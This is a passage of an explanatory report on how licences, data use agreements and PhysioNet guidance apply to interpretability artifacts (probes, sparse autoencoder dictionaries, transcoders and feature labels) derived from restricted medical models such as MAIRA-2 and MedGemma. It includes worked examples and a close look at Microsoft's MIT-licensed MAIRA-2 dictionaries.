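# Governance of interpretability artifacts derived from restricted or domain-licensed models

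## Activations, probes, dictionaries and the rules attached to restricted models

Interpretability researchers study how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. They run inputs through the model, record the numbers it computes, and look for patterns in those numbers that a person can name. This work produces by-products such as files of recorded numbers, small classifiers, and dictionaries of labeled internal patterns. Any by-product that people can share separately from the model is an interpretability artifact.

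Developers share many models in medicine and genomics only with people who accept certain terms or whose applications they approve, and they keep some models on their own computers. It is often unclear whether these restrictions also cover by-products such as activations, probes and dictionaries, and who is responsible if one of them causes harm. The answers depend largely on what a given file contains, so this section first follows one chest X-ray report through a model.

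### From a report to a list of numbers

MAIRA-2, which drafts the findings section of radiology reports, is a gated model, so users must accept its terms before they can download its weights (the numbers fixed in training). Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2* includes a worked example with front and side X-rays of a patient who was short of breath. The images come from the openly licensed IU X-ray collection. The model's draft begins "There is a large right pleural effusion with associated right basilar atelectasis", meaning fluid around the right lung and partial collapse at its base.

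To process such a case, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each X-ray into 1,369 image tokens. The tokens pass through 32 layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation, for every token. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at layer 15, near the middle, for cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of de-identified chest X-rays and reports. A case averaged 3,358 tokens, or almost 14 million numbers at that layer, because the input can include up to three images and an earlier report. The researchers then discarded the boilerplate and all but the last token of each image, which left about 220 activations per case.

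An activation is a list of numbers that together carry information about the input, even though a radiologist could not look up the meaning of any single number. This information is sometimes enough to reconstruct the input, which is called inversion.

An embedding is an activation, usually from a late layer, that compactly summarizes a whole image, text or sequence. *KRONOS2*, a gated model for images of proteins in tissue, computes one embedding of 768 numbers for each small patch of tissue. Embeddings are the easiest artifact for medical researchers to share, because a few hundred numbers replace a large image.

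### Probes

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and that the activation at the word "effusion" in the sample report was $h = (2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.2)$. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. A researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on activations from many patients for whom the presence or absence of an effusion is already known. If the fit gives $w = (1.5,\ -0.5,\ 0)$ and $b = -1.5$, the sum is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 = 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, the probe's estimate of the chance of an effusion is 73%.

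Fitting a probe does not change the model's weights. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP, a chest X-ray encoder, and trained only the probes' weights. For activations the size of MAIRA-2's, the finished probe would be a file of 4,097 numbers, none of them copied from the model's weights.

A probe can also pick up information that is missing from the model's answers, which an outside auditor would want to know about. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" on all 432 confirmed cases of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in one dataset. Yet a linear probe on its last-layer activations ranked a random positive image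 above a random negative one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result calls for caution because, in a different dataset, the probe for another model, Lingshu, had partly learned to detect chest drains. Many of the pneumothorax patients in that dataset already had a drain, and when the researchers kept only the 92 positive images without a visible one, the probe dropped from 79% to 60% on the same measure. Kale and Bajwa also warn that a successful probe shows that a finding is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

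Probes can also detect or predict errors. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses the same formula, without the $b$, to calculate the probability that a language model's answer is false, and one version does this before the model has generated the answer. *ReXTrust* (2024) describes a larger, non-linear detector that flags invented findings in AI-generated radiology reports. This detector processes the activations of all tokens together and did better than a variant that processed each token separately.

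### Sparse autoencoders, feature labels and steering

With a probe the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding out what there is. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The set is the dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the classic form of the training objective. With the encoder and decoder written out, the whole thing is:

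$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder computes a code $f$ with one entry per feature, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) by its entry in the code and sums the results to get a reconstruction $\hat h$. The first part of the loss $L$ is the reconstruction error. The second part is the sum of the code's entries, weighted by $\lambda$, which makes training favour codes with few active features.

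This example reuses the toy activation, with a dictionary of four features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and subtracts 0.3 from each result. The decoder has no bias.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · h | Minus 0.3 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.7 |
| Atelectasis | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Pacemaker | (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
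| Clear lungs | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.04 | −1.34 | 0 |

Two of the four features are active. The reconstruction is 1.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.7, 0.7, 0), which differs from the original by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.22. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sparsity term is 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, so the loss is 0.46. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce this loss over millions of activations.

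Newer designs drop the sparsity term and keep only the largest entries of the code. Bouzid and colleagues used such a design for MAIRA-2, with 16,384 features, of which 256 are active on average. The encoder and decoder together have about 134 million weights, and they were trained on 34.7 million lists of 4,096 activations, or about 142 billion numbers. The dictionary is therefore roughly a thousandth the size of its training data and cannot store every patient's activations individually, but it may still retain traces of some patients.

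At this stage a feature is only a numbered direction. To label the features, Bouzid and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 text examples per feature, some in which the feature was strongly active and some in which it was inactive, and had it write a short description. They then tested each description on up to 200 new examples by measuring how well a language model could predict from the description alone whether the feature would be active. Feature 6412 was labeled "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies" and scored 0.84 out of a possible 1. It would probably be active on the sample report above.

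Feature labels are still judgments. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina".

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding, removing or fixing a feature while the model runs. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, steered three models that generate chest X-ray reports. They edit the code $f$ into a new code $f'$, setting harmful features to zero and doubling helpful ones, and then change the activation by the difference this makes:

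$$h' = h + \alpha\,[\mathrm{decode}(f') - \mathrm{decode}(f)]$$

In the toy example, setting the effusion feature to zero gives a difference of (−1.7, 0, 0). Adding this difference at full strength ($\alpha = 1$) changes the activation to (0.3, 1.0, 0.2) and lowers the probe's estimate of an effusion from 73% to 18%. It also keeps the 0.2 in the third place, which the dictionary failed to reconstruct and which would be lost if the reconstruction replaced the activation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing activations with reconstructions quickly made the reports worse, while adding the difference raised their overall score for report quality by 5% to 17%, depending on the model. The same operation would work just as well for someone who wanted to remove findings from reports.

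### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, the MLP, that works on one token at a time. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates this block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with almost the same formulas as a sparse autoencoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

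$$L = \lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A sparse autoencoder must reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder must reproduce the MLP's output for that input. If $x$ is the toy activation and the toy encoder is unchanged, the code is again (1.7, 0.7, 0, 0). Suppose the MLP's output is (0.1, 0.7, 2.5). If the decoder vectors are (0, 0, 1) for the effusion feature and (0, 1, 1) for atelectasis, the transcoder's output is (0, 0.7, 2.4), with a squared error of 0.02.

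Researchers test a transcoder by replacing the MLP with it and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. A good transcoder can therefore replace part of the model. It also allows some analysis without the model or any patient data. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of an early feature on a later one is the early feature's activation times a fixed number, which depends only on the weights of the two transcoders.

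*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoder features with the individual neurons of the models they imitate. In one late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 features had a close match for 78% of the neurons, and one with 256,000 features had a match for 93%. A match required a cosine similarity of 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, so the matched features resemble the neurons but are not copies of them. Matches were much rarer in early layers. The matches still support the argument that a transcoder derives from the model's weights, and no evidence of this kind exists for probes.

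### What each file contains

| Artifact | Contents | Use without the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, embeddings | Numbers computed from particular patients | Training probes, finding similar cases, attempting inversion. Adding new patients needs the model. |
| Sparse codes | The active features for particular patients | The same, and easier to interpret if labels come with them |
| Probe | Usually a few thousand weights fitted to many patients | Very little, unless someone has released activations from the same model and layer |
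| Sparse autoencoder | Weights fitted to activations from many patients | Comparing features with each other, or encoding activations that others have released |
| Transcoder | Weights fitted to the inputs and outputs of one MLP | Tracing fixed links between features. Running it on a new case needs the rest of the model. |
| Feature labels | Short descriptions, sometimes with example texts or images from patients | Anyone can read them |

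Sparse codes deserve more caution than their size suggests, because a few features can retain much of the information in an embedding. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of CT and MRI images and report that ten features recover 87.8% of the full embedding's performance at classifying anatomy. The percentage slightly overstates the result, because a model with random weights already scored about 0.61 to 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Ten features scored about 0.80 and the full embedding 0.91. The sparse autoencoders' features also captured patients' demographics.

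### Why developers restrict models, and how

MAIRA-2 is restricted partly because it was trained on patient data from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset hosted by PhysioNet, a medical research data repository maintained by an MIT laboratory. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat any model they derive from the data as containing sensitive information. Another reason is that MAIRA-2 lacks clinical approval. Microsoft Research offers it for research and development only, states that nobody has established its performance in clinical use, and puts sole responsibility on the user.

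Commercial interests are another reason for restricting models. Microsoft lists free medical models alongside premium ones with closed weights, which customers access over the network under an enterprise licence. Paige bars commercial use of Virchow2, its model for microscope images of tissue, without its approval. It also forbids misuses including re-identifying patients in the training data, unlawful discrimination and malware.

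The lightest form of restriction is the click-through, in which the user gives contact details, ticks a box, and downloads the model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, developers who post models on the site can approve access requests automatically or individually, and can withdraw access at any time. Withdrawal stops further downloads but does not remove copies that users already have or any activations they computed with them.

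Institutional approval has more conditions. Paige requires an institutional email address, makes each colleague register separately, and by default rejects companies that have not explained their purpose. The KRONOS2 terms also require an institutional email address.

Both models carry the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which allows sharing with credit but prohibits commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. The access terms add a broad definition of "model derivative", the term for whatever a licence treats as derived from the model and therefore subject to its terms. For Virchow2, the definition includes "models trained on outputs from the Virchow2 Model" and datasets created from the model. Under that wording, a probe fitted to Virchow2 embeddings and a file of the embeddings are both model derivatives.

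But the wording appears in a sentence about commercial use, and the sentence prohibiting redistribution covers copies of the model itself. An academic who gives a probe away for research therefore has a stronger legal position than one who sells it, unless a court treats the probe as an altered version of the model.

A data use agreement is a contract that a researcher signs to get restricted data. Under PhysioNet's agreement, researchers promise to use the data only for scientific research, not to share access, and not to try to identify anyone. They must also complete training in protecting human subjects. PhysioNet offers the same terms as a licence, in which it disclaims all liability for what people do with the data.

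Secure environments are the strictest arrangement. Researchers analyse health data inside a controlled computing facility, and staff check anything the researchers want to take out. If that includes a file of activations, someone has to decide whether it counts as a result or as patient data.

### Three sets of rules for one file

Suppose a researcher runs MIMIC-CXR images through a gated model, fits a probe for effusions and posts it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the file. The model's licence applies if its definition of a model derivative covers the probe. The MIMIC-CXR data use agreement may also apply, because the probe's weights were fitted to patients' images. The MIT licence applies to everyone who downloads the probe.

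These rules bind different people. The researcher accepted the model's licence and signed the data use agreement. A stranger who downloads the probe has accepted only the MIT licence, and can sell the probe without learning that the other two agreements exist. To prevent this, a developer or data holder can include a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who passes the material on to impose the same restrictions on recipients. Without one, the developer or data holder has to rely on copyright or privacy law, which apply without a signature. Assessing an artifact therefore requires checking how the model's licence defines a derivative, what status the file has under the data agreement, and whether the publisher has granted more rights than it was free to give.

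Shabalin and Piotrowski's non-medical work involved four sets of terms. They used Gemma 3 under Google's Gemma Terms of Use. The transcoders that others had trained for it carry a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, and Shabalin and Piotrowski released their own transcoders under the MIT licence. For recorded activations, they used a collection of chat conversations with a fourth licence. Listing the licences separately is good practice, but it does not settle whether Google's terms extend to the transcoders.

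The MIMIC-CXR data agreement already affects what radiology researchers publish. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues read it as prohibiting them from reprinting the dataset's images and reports, so they took their example reports from IU X-ray. They still released the lists of features they had selected with the help of MIMIC-CXR.

PhysioNet's guidance is stricter than its data use agreement, whose ten clauses don't mention models, activations or anything else derived from the data. The 2024 guidelines say that people who want to share a derived dataset or model "should" do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. This works like a flow-down clause, but it appears in a news item, not in the agreement that researchers sign. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies the ban on sharing access to sending MIMIC data or its derivatives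 to outside services, which affects anyone who labels features by showing patient reports to a hosted language model. A researcher who posts a MIMIC-trained probe outside PhysioNet has departed from the guidelines and may also have broken the agreement, depending on whether handing over the probe counts as sharing "access to PhysioNet restricted data".

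## Microsoft's openly licensed dictionary for the radiology model MAIRA-2

In July 2025 Microsoft researchers released a set of dictionaries for MAIRA-2, with a paper and files of feature labels. The model is gated and the patient data used to build the dictionaries is restricted, but the dictionaries are released under one of the most permissive software licences.

| Material | Terms |
|---|---|
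| MIMIC-CXR images and reports | PhysioNet's data use agreement |
| MAIRA-2 | Gated, under a Microsoft research licence |
| Dictionaries and label files | MIT licence, beside a statement that they are for research only |

Microsoft's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE* lists three dictionaries, with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 features. The two smaller ones come with labels. The paper deals mainly with the 16,384-feature dictionary.

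### How the researchers built the dictionary

Bouzid and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 on 158,555 training studies from MIMIC-CXR and kept the layer-15 activations of 34.7 million tokens. They chose a middle layer because earlier work on language models had found the most abstract features there. The studies probably come from about 55,000 patients. Microsoft Research lists 55,218 MIMIC-CXR "examples" in MAIRA-2's training data, and these appear to be patients, because its figures for the model's three datasets add up to 226,077 and the paper counts 226,000 unique patients.

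The input to each run included the images, the reason for the scan, and the radiologist's findings. A feature that is active at the words "pleural effusion" may therefore track the fluid in the image, the phrase in the text, or both.

According to the card, the researchers left out all image tokens, but according to the paper, they kept the last token of each image. The labels support the paper's account, since some describe features that are active exactly where an image appears in the input.

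The dictionaries follow a design called Matryoshka, after the nested dolls. Large dictionaries tend to split one concept across several narrow features. To discourage this, training rewards a good reconstruction of each activation $x$ from the first $m_1$ features alone, then from the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set:

$$L(x) = \sum_j \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

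Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features, and the last term helps revive features that have stopped activating. With 16,384 features, the nested sizes should have been 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, so that the first 1,024 features had to cover the broadest concepts. Bouzid and colleagues found that they had accidentally reversed the order of the groups, so the innermost dictionary had 8,192 features and the next had 12,288. They report in an appendix that the mistake seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The card lists the groups in the same reversed order without mentioning the mistake.

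A dictionary of 65,536 features reconstructed the activations best. The researchers chose one a quarter of that size, partly because they had to pay for GPT-4o to read examples for every feature.

### How good the labels are

GPT-4o produced labels for 16,299 of the 16,384 features. To test the labels, Bouzid and colleagues scored GPT-4o's predictions of where each feature would be active with a standard measure called F1:

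$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of predicted activations that were real. Recall, $R$, is the share of real activations that GPT-4o predicted. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the score for random guessing when half the examples are active.

The scores in between are weaker evidence for the labels than they appear. A grader that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Vague labels make a grader more likely to answer "active", which fits the researchers' finding that recall was consistently higher than precision. Feature 6727, which is active on 86.8% of tokens, has a label about detailed comparison with prior images and a score of 0.67.

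The highest-scoring labels are specific. Features for surgical clips, chest tubes and a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high) all scored above 0.9. By contrast, 17 features share the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings" and scored 0.50. The label for a feature active on 99.3% of tokens scored 0.40. Among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, the researchers counted seven apparent repetitions.

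The researchers gave GPT-4o only text, not X-rays, because others had questioned how well such models interpret chest images. The pleural effusion label's score of 0.84 therefore means that the text around a token predicts the feature well, but it doesn't show whether the feature tracks fluid on the image. To check this, an outside auditor would need MAIRA-2 and X-rays with independent diagnoses.

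It is hard to tell whether 1.8% is a poor result for a dictionary of this kind. Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly all of their features, and they point out that most earlier papers report scores for only a selection.

### What happened when the researchers steered the model

Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by 10 or −10, to the activation of every token while the model drafted a report. They tried 67 features on a validation set of 7,906 studies. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for changes to the intended concept and one for all other changes. Any score above 0.1 counted as a change.

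With positive steering, about 35% of the reports did not change. In the rest, unintended changes were more common than intended ones. The most selective feature, for clear lungs, changed only its own concept in 11.3% of reports. The pleural effusion feature produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of reports. The features for rib fractures, telephone notifications and scoliosis produced unintended changes in more than half of the reports and the intended change in almost none.

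These are some of the paper's examples, all of them reports that MAIRA-2 generated:

| Feature | Before steering | After steering | Intended / other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, added | New opacity, possibly pneumonia | Lungs clear | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion, added | No effusion, and an opacity that may be an early infection | Small effusion on the left, and an opacity that may be atelectasis | 1.0 / 0.2 |
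| Telephone notification, added | One small effusion, no pneumothorax | A pneumothorax and a second effusion, but no telephone call | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Scoliosis, added | Normal chest | Signs of sarcoidosis and wires from chest surgery, but no scoliosis | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Pacemaker, removed | Pacemaker, mild calcification of the aorta | Pacemaker still present, calcification gone | 0.0 / 0.2 |

The first row is a complete success by the researchers' measure. In a hospital it could be a missed pneumonia.

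The 67 features are a favourable sample. Bouzid and colleagues were testing whether steering could work at all, so they started with features whose labels scored above 0.85 and added others that are often active, because early results suggested that frequently active features steer better. Features that steered well in one direction also tended to steer well in the other (rank correlation 0.90).

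The measurements have weaknesses too. The judge was a language model, and its instructions were inconsistent. They defined the second score as the degree to which the rest of the report "stayed unchanged" but assigned 1 to strong changes, so the intended meaning had to come from ten worked examples. Some apparent failures are unavoidable, since a report that already describes effusions on both sides cannot gain another. The researchers do not know whether the failures come from the dictionary, the steering method, the labels or the judge. They also cite a benchmark in which almost all steering methods did much worse than prompting or fine-tuning.

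Someone using this dictionary to make MAIRA-2 omit a particular finding would succeed only some of the time and would usually introduce other errors.

### An MIT licence beside a research-only statement

The MIT licence allows use, modification, sublicensing and sale on the one condition that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text, which also disclaims warranty and liability. The licence is unrelated to PhysioNet's terms, although MIT hosts PhysioNet. Microsoft names this licence on the dictionaries' card and also states there that they are "shared for research purposes only" and that any non-research use is "out of scope".

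That statement probably does not bind a company that downloads a dictionary, because it is not one of the licence's conditions and nobody has to agree to it. Users must confirm a notice before downloading MAIRA-2, but the dictionaries' page shows no such notice.

A developer who wants to prohibit commercial use can write the limit into the licence, as the Chinese company MiniMax did for its M2.7 model. The model's terms, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *minimax-non-commercial-2026* (2026), follow the MIT wording but grant permission "for non-commercial purposes". With that change, the text is no longer the MIT licence. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) makes the same point about the "Modified MIT License" on some Kimi and Mistral models, which it counts as neither MIT nor open source. If Microsoft's research-only statement were a binding term, the dictionaries would not be under the MIT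 licence either, and the card would name the wrong licence.

Microsoft could argue that the card and the licence form a single offer, in which the specific limit overrides the general permission. This might persuade a court if it was clear that the user had read the card. But courts often interpret unclear terms against the party that drafted them, and Microsoft drafted the card and chose the licence.

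The history of RAD-DINO, a Microsoft chest X-ray encoder related to the one inside MAIRA-2, also suggests that the statement only describes a purpose. In August 2024, a Microsoft developer replaced RAD-DINO's MIT licence with the research licence (fepegar, 2024, *Change license*). In April 2025, under the research licence, Microsoft's Azure catalogue described the encoder as shared "for research purposes only". Microsoft returned to the MIT licence in about July 2025, according to the file history of its *rad-dino* repository. The same sentence appears in Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO* today. Since Microsoft uses the sentence under a licence that permits commercial use, the sentence itself probably does not prohibit such use.

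It is also unclear whether anyone holds copyright in the labels, because GPT-4o wrote them and US copyright law requires a human author. If nobody does, nobody needs a licence to copy them, and Microsoft could enforce the research-only statement only against someone who had agreed to it.

The main obstacle to using the dictionary commercially is MAIRA-2's licence, which does not allow commercial use. A company could sell copies of the dictionary or reuse its labels as a list of chest X-ray concepts, but it would have to run MAIRA-2 to find out which features are active for a new patient.

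### What changes because Microsoft owns the model

A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's *maira-2* page shows the model still gated and still under a licence that Microsoft abbreviates as MSRLA. The standard text of Microsoft's research licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids users to distribute a model, host it for others or reverse engineer it. If MAIRA-2's licence matches the standard text, an outside laboratory that wanted to publish its own dictionary would face two difficulties that Microsoft did not.

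The ban on reverse engineering could cover mechanistic interpretability, which Bouzid and colleagues describe as "reverse-engineering the internal computations of neural networks". Microsoft would find it awkward to enforce the ban against interpretability researchers, because it released the dictionaries for "interpretability analysis of MAIRA-2". A cautious university lawyer might still ask for written permission.

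The other difficulty is the ban on distribution. Unlike Google's terms for its medical model MedGemma, Microsoft's standard text does not define a model derivative. It lets users publish their results if the publication includes no "material or substantial portion" of what Microsoft licensed. An outside laboratory could argue that a dictionary is a result, since none of its weights come from the model. The argument would be weaker for a transcoder, which imitates part of the model.

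As the owner, Microsoft can offer the dictionaries on easier terms than the model, and it can change either licence later, as it did with RAD-DINO. People who already have the dictionaries under the MIT licence would have a strong claim to keep using them, because that licence has no clause allowing Microsoft to withdraw it.

Microsoft does not own everything that went into the dictionaries. It made MAIRA-2's language model by fine-tuning Vicuna v1.5, which is based on Meta's Llama 2, and the activations came from MIMIC-CXR patients' data. Microsoft can grant only its own rights under the MIT licence, so any rights that Meta, PhysioNet or the patients have are unaffected.

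### Whether PhysioNet's guidance covers the dictionary

PhysioNet's April 2024 guidelines ask researchers to share derived datasets and models under the source agreement, but they do not define "derived". They mention resources that come from MIMIC and resources that augment it, for example with annotations. MIMIC's own site repeats the guidelines in nearly the same words. The missing definition is also a problem for MAIRA-2, which Microsoft's shruthib posted on Hugging Face in October 2024 (*Model Release*, 2024).

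The ordinary meaning of the words favours including the dictionary. On the card, Microsoft defines a sparse autoencoder as "a model" and names MIMIC-CXR as the source of its training data. Training fitted the weights to activations computed from patients' images and reports. PhysioNet advises caution because a model may contain sensitive information, and that reason applies to these weights too. Attackers can sometimes recover private details from activations. Rare features deserve the most caution. The raised-hemidiaphragm feature was active at only 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens, so a few patients may have shaped its direction. MS-CXR, a set of annotations on MIMIC-CXR that Microsoft researchers created, is also a precedent, because PhysioNet distributes it under the same agreement as MIMIC-CXR.

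The same precedent also supports the case against, because MS-CXR marks findings on particular patients' X-rays and is therefore much closer to the data than a dictionary is. The naming rule in PhysioNet's guidelines also suggests that they cover datasets like MS-CXR, since it asks for "Ext" in the name to indicate an extracted subset or an extension with annotations. A direction in the dictionary is a list of 4,096 numbers, which is neither a subset nor an annotated extension, and a label such as "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" doesn't describe a particular patient.

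A broad reading would also be hard to limit, because a table of regression coefficients is also a model fitted to patient data, and medical researchers print such tables in journals. PhysioNet's data use agreement assumes that researchers will publish, and requires those who openly share their results to put their code in an open repository. The agreement does not include the guidelines' recommendation on derived models.

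The dictionary is a derived model in the ordinary sense, even if the risk to patients turns out to be small, but the label files are closer to published results. Microsoft says they contain a description of each feature, its test scores and a count of how often it was active. The assessment would have been different if the files had included the report excerpts behind each label, because PhysioNet tells researchers on its *What is credentialing?* page not to publish individual MIMIC notes or images without the patient's explicit consent.

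Neither Microsoft nor PhysioNet has publicly explained how the guidelines apply to this release. The paper and the card mention no permission from PhysioNet, Microsoft's publication page only announces the release, and PhysioNet has made no public statement about the dictionaries. The lack of an explanation is not evidence of a breach. Microsoft may have private permission, both organizations may think the guidelines do not apply, or nobody may have asked.

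If Microsoft had shared the dictionary through PhysioNet, auditors and other researchers would each have needed PhysioNet's approval, and PhysioNet (2026) warned in June that staffing changes were likely to cause significant delays.

One possible compromise is to hold a model's users to the same terms as the data's users, as a flow-down clause would. Stanford researchers do this with a model on Hugging Face, which users can download only after accepting the licence of EHRSHOT, a restricted collection of health records, and proving that they have completed the training PhysioNet requires. PhysioNet tested a similar arrangement in March 2024. In the access form for *gated-model-test*, katielink asks for a PhysioNet username and promises access within minutes to people with the right credentials. In June 2026, *gated-model-test* was still the only model on PhysioNet's Hugging Face account.

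### Sending patients' reports to GPT-4o

The labels raise a separate issue because GPT-4o wrote them from excerpts that included text from patients' reports. Each excerpt contained MAIRA-2's whole text input up to the chosen token, plus the next 100 characters. Across all features, Bouzid and colleagues sent GPT-4o about 815,000 excerpts to write the labels and up to 3.3 million to test them, with many excerpts coming from the same reports.

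The rules in force at the time were in PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), which stated that the data use agreement prohibits sending MIMIC data through the interfaces of companies such as OpenAI. PhysioNet suggested four alternatives. The first was Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, on condition that researchers opt out of human review of their data. Bouzid and colleagues used GPT-4o through Azure but do not mention the opt-out in their paper.

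Since Azure belongs to Microsoft, the reports may never have left the company. This alone would not satisfy the agreement, because each researcher promises PhysioNet not to share access with "anyone else", which would include a colleague who reviewed the prompts for abuse.

In September 2025, two months after the paper, PhysioNet issued stricter rules. Outside services must not retain any MIMIC data, and PhysioNet no longer recommends any particular service. It strongly recommends running language models locally and tells researchers not to use a service whose data handling they cannot fully verify. A team repeating the labeling today would have to follow these rules.

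The 2025 notice also mentions "derivatives" of the MIMIC datasets, again without defining the term. This could affect the steering experiment, in which GPT-4o compared pairs of reports that MAIRA-2 had generated about real MIMIC-CXR patients, with more than half a million pairs for positive steering alone. If these reports count as derivatives, researchers who use a hosted model to judge them need the same guarantees as those who send it the original reports.

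## MedGemma transcoders and Google's definition of a model derivative

Microsoft could choose its own terms for the MAIRA-2 dictionaries because it owned the model. In 2026 Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan, of the University of New Haven's SAIL Lab, released transcoders for a model they did not own, Google's MedGemma-4B. It belongs to a family of models for medical text and images that Google built on its general-purpose Gemma 3 models. Google allows any use that complies with its health terms, according to its *MedGemma* page. Those terms define a model derivative, so the definition can be checked against the files that interpretability researchers produce.

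### How closely the transcoders imitate MedGemma

SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* consists of one transcoder for layer 17 and one for layer 29. The researchers picked these layers because their earlier audit, PSF-Med, had linked one feature in each to cases where rewording a question changed the model's answer.

Each transcoder approximates an MLP with 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs, using 20,480 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. Its encoder and decoder together have about 105 million weights. SAIL Lab trained the transcoders for eleven passes over about 145,000 reports from ReXGradient-160K, a chest X-ray dataset, using only the findings and impression (summary) sections. The training data included no images, and the researchers have not tested the transcoders on image tokens.

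Their main measure of quality is explained variance, which researchers usually compute as

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar y \rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is the MLP's real output for a token, $\hat y$ is the transcoder's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average output. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a transcoder that always predicted the average would score 0. SAIL Lab used 64 documents of each kind:

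| Text | Layer 17: explained variance | Layer 17: active features | Layer 29: explained variance | Layer 29: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 0.9964 | 28.8 | 0.9985 | 27.1 |
| Clinical questions from PSF-Med | 0.9648 | 55.0 | 0.9627 | 60.1 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.8840 | 36.1 | 0.9611 | 34.7 |

Explained variance is about 11 points lower on Wikipedia than on radiology reports at layer 17, and about 4 points lower at layer 29. SAIL Lab takes this as evidence that layer 17's computation is specialized for medicine and layer 29's is more generic. The layers differ much less in relative terms. The unexplained share rises about 32-fold at layer 17 (from 0.36% to 11.6%) and about 26-fold at layer 29 (from 0.15% to 3.9%). The layer 29 transcoder also did hardly better on clinical questions than on Wikipedia, so it may have learned the style of radiology reports more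 than their medical content. Explained variance also does not measure how well MedGemma would work with a transcoder in place of the MLP.

The scores on radiology reports matter most for the licensing question. On such text, each transcoder reproduces more than 99.6% of the variation in the output of one block of Google's model.

The transcoders' card gives no licence. SAIL Lab notes that Google's health terms govern MedGemma and that the transcoders "are derived from MedGemma activations", but does not say whether those terms also govern the transcoders. If Sadanandan and Behzadan hold copyright in the files, the lack of a licence means that nobody else has an express right to alter or republish them, and an outside auditor can be less certain of what is allowed than with the MIT-licensed dictionaries for MAIRA-2.

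### ReXGradient's licence

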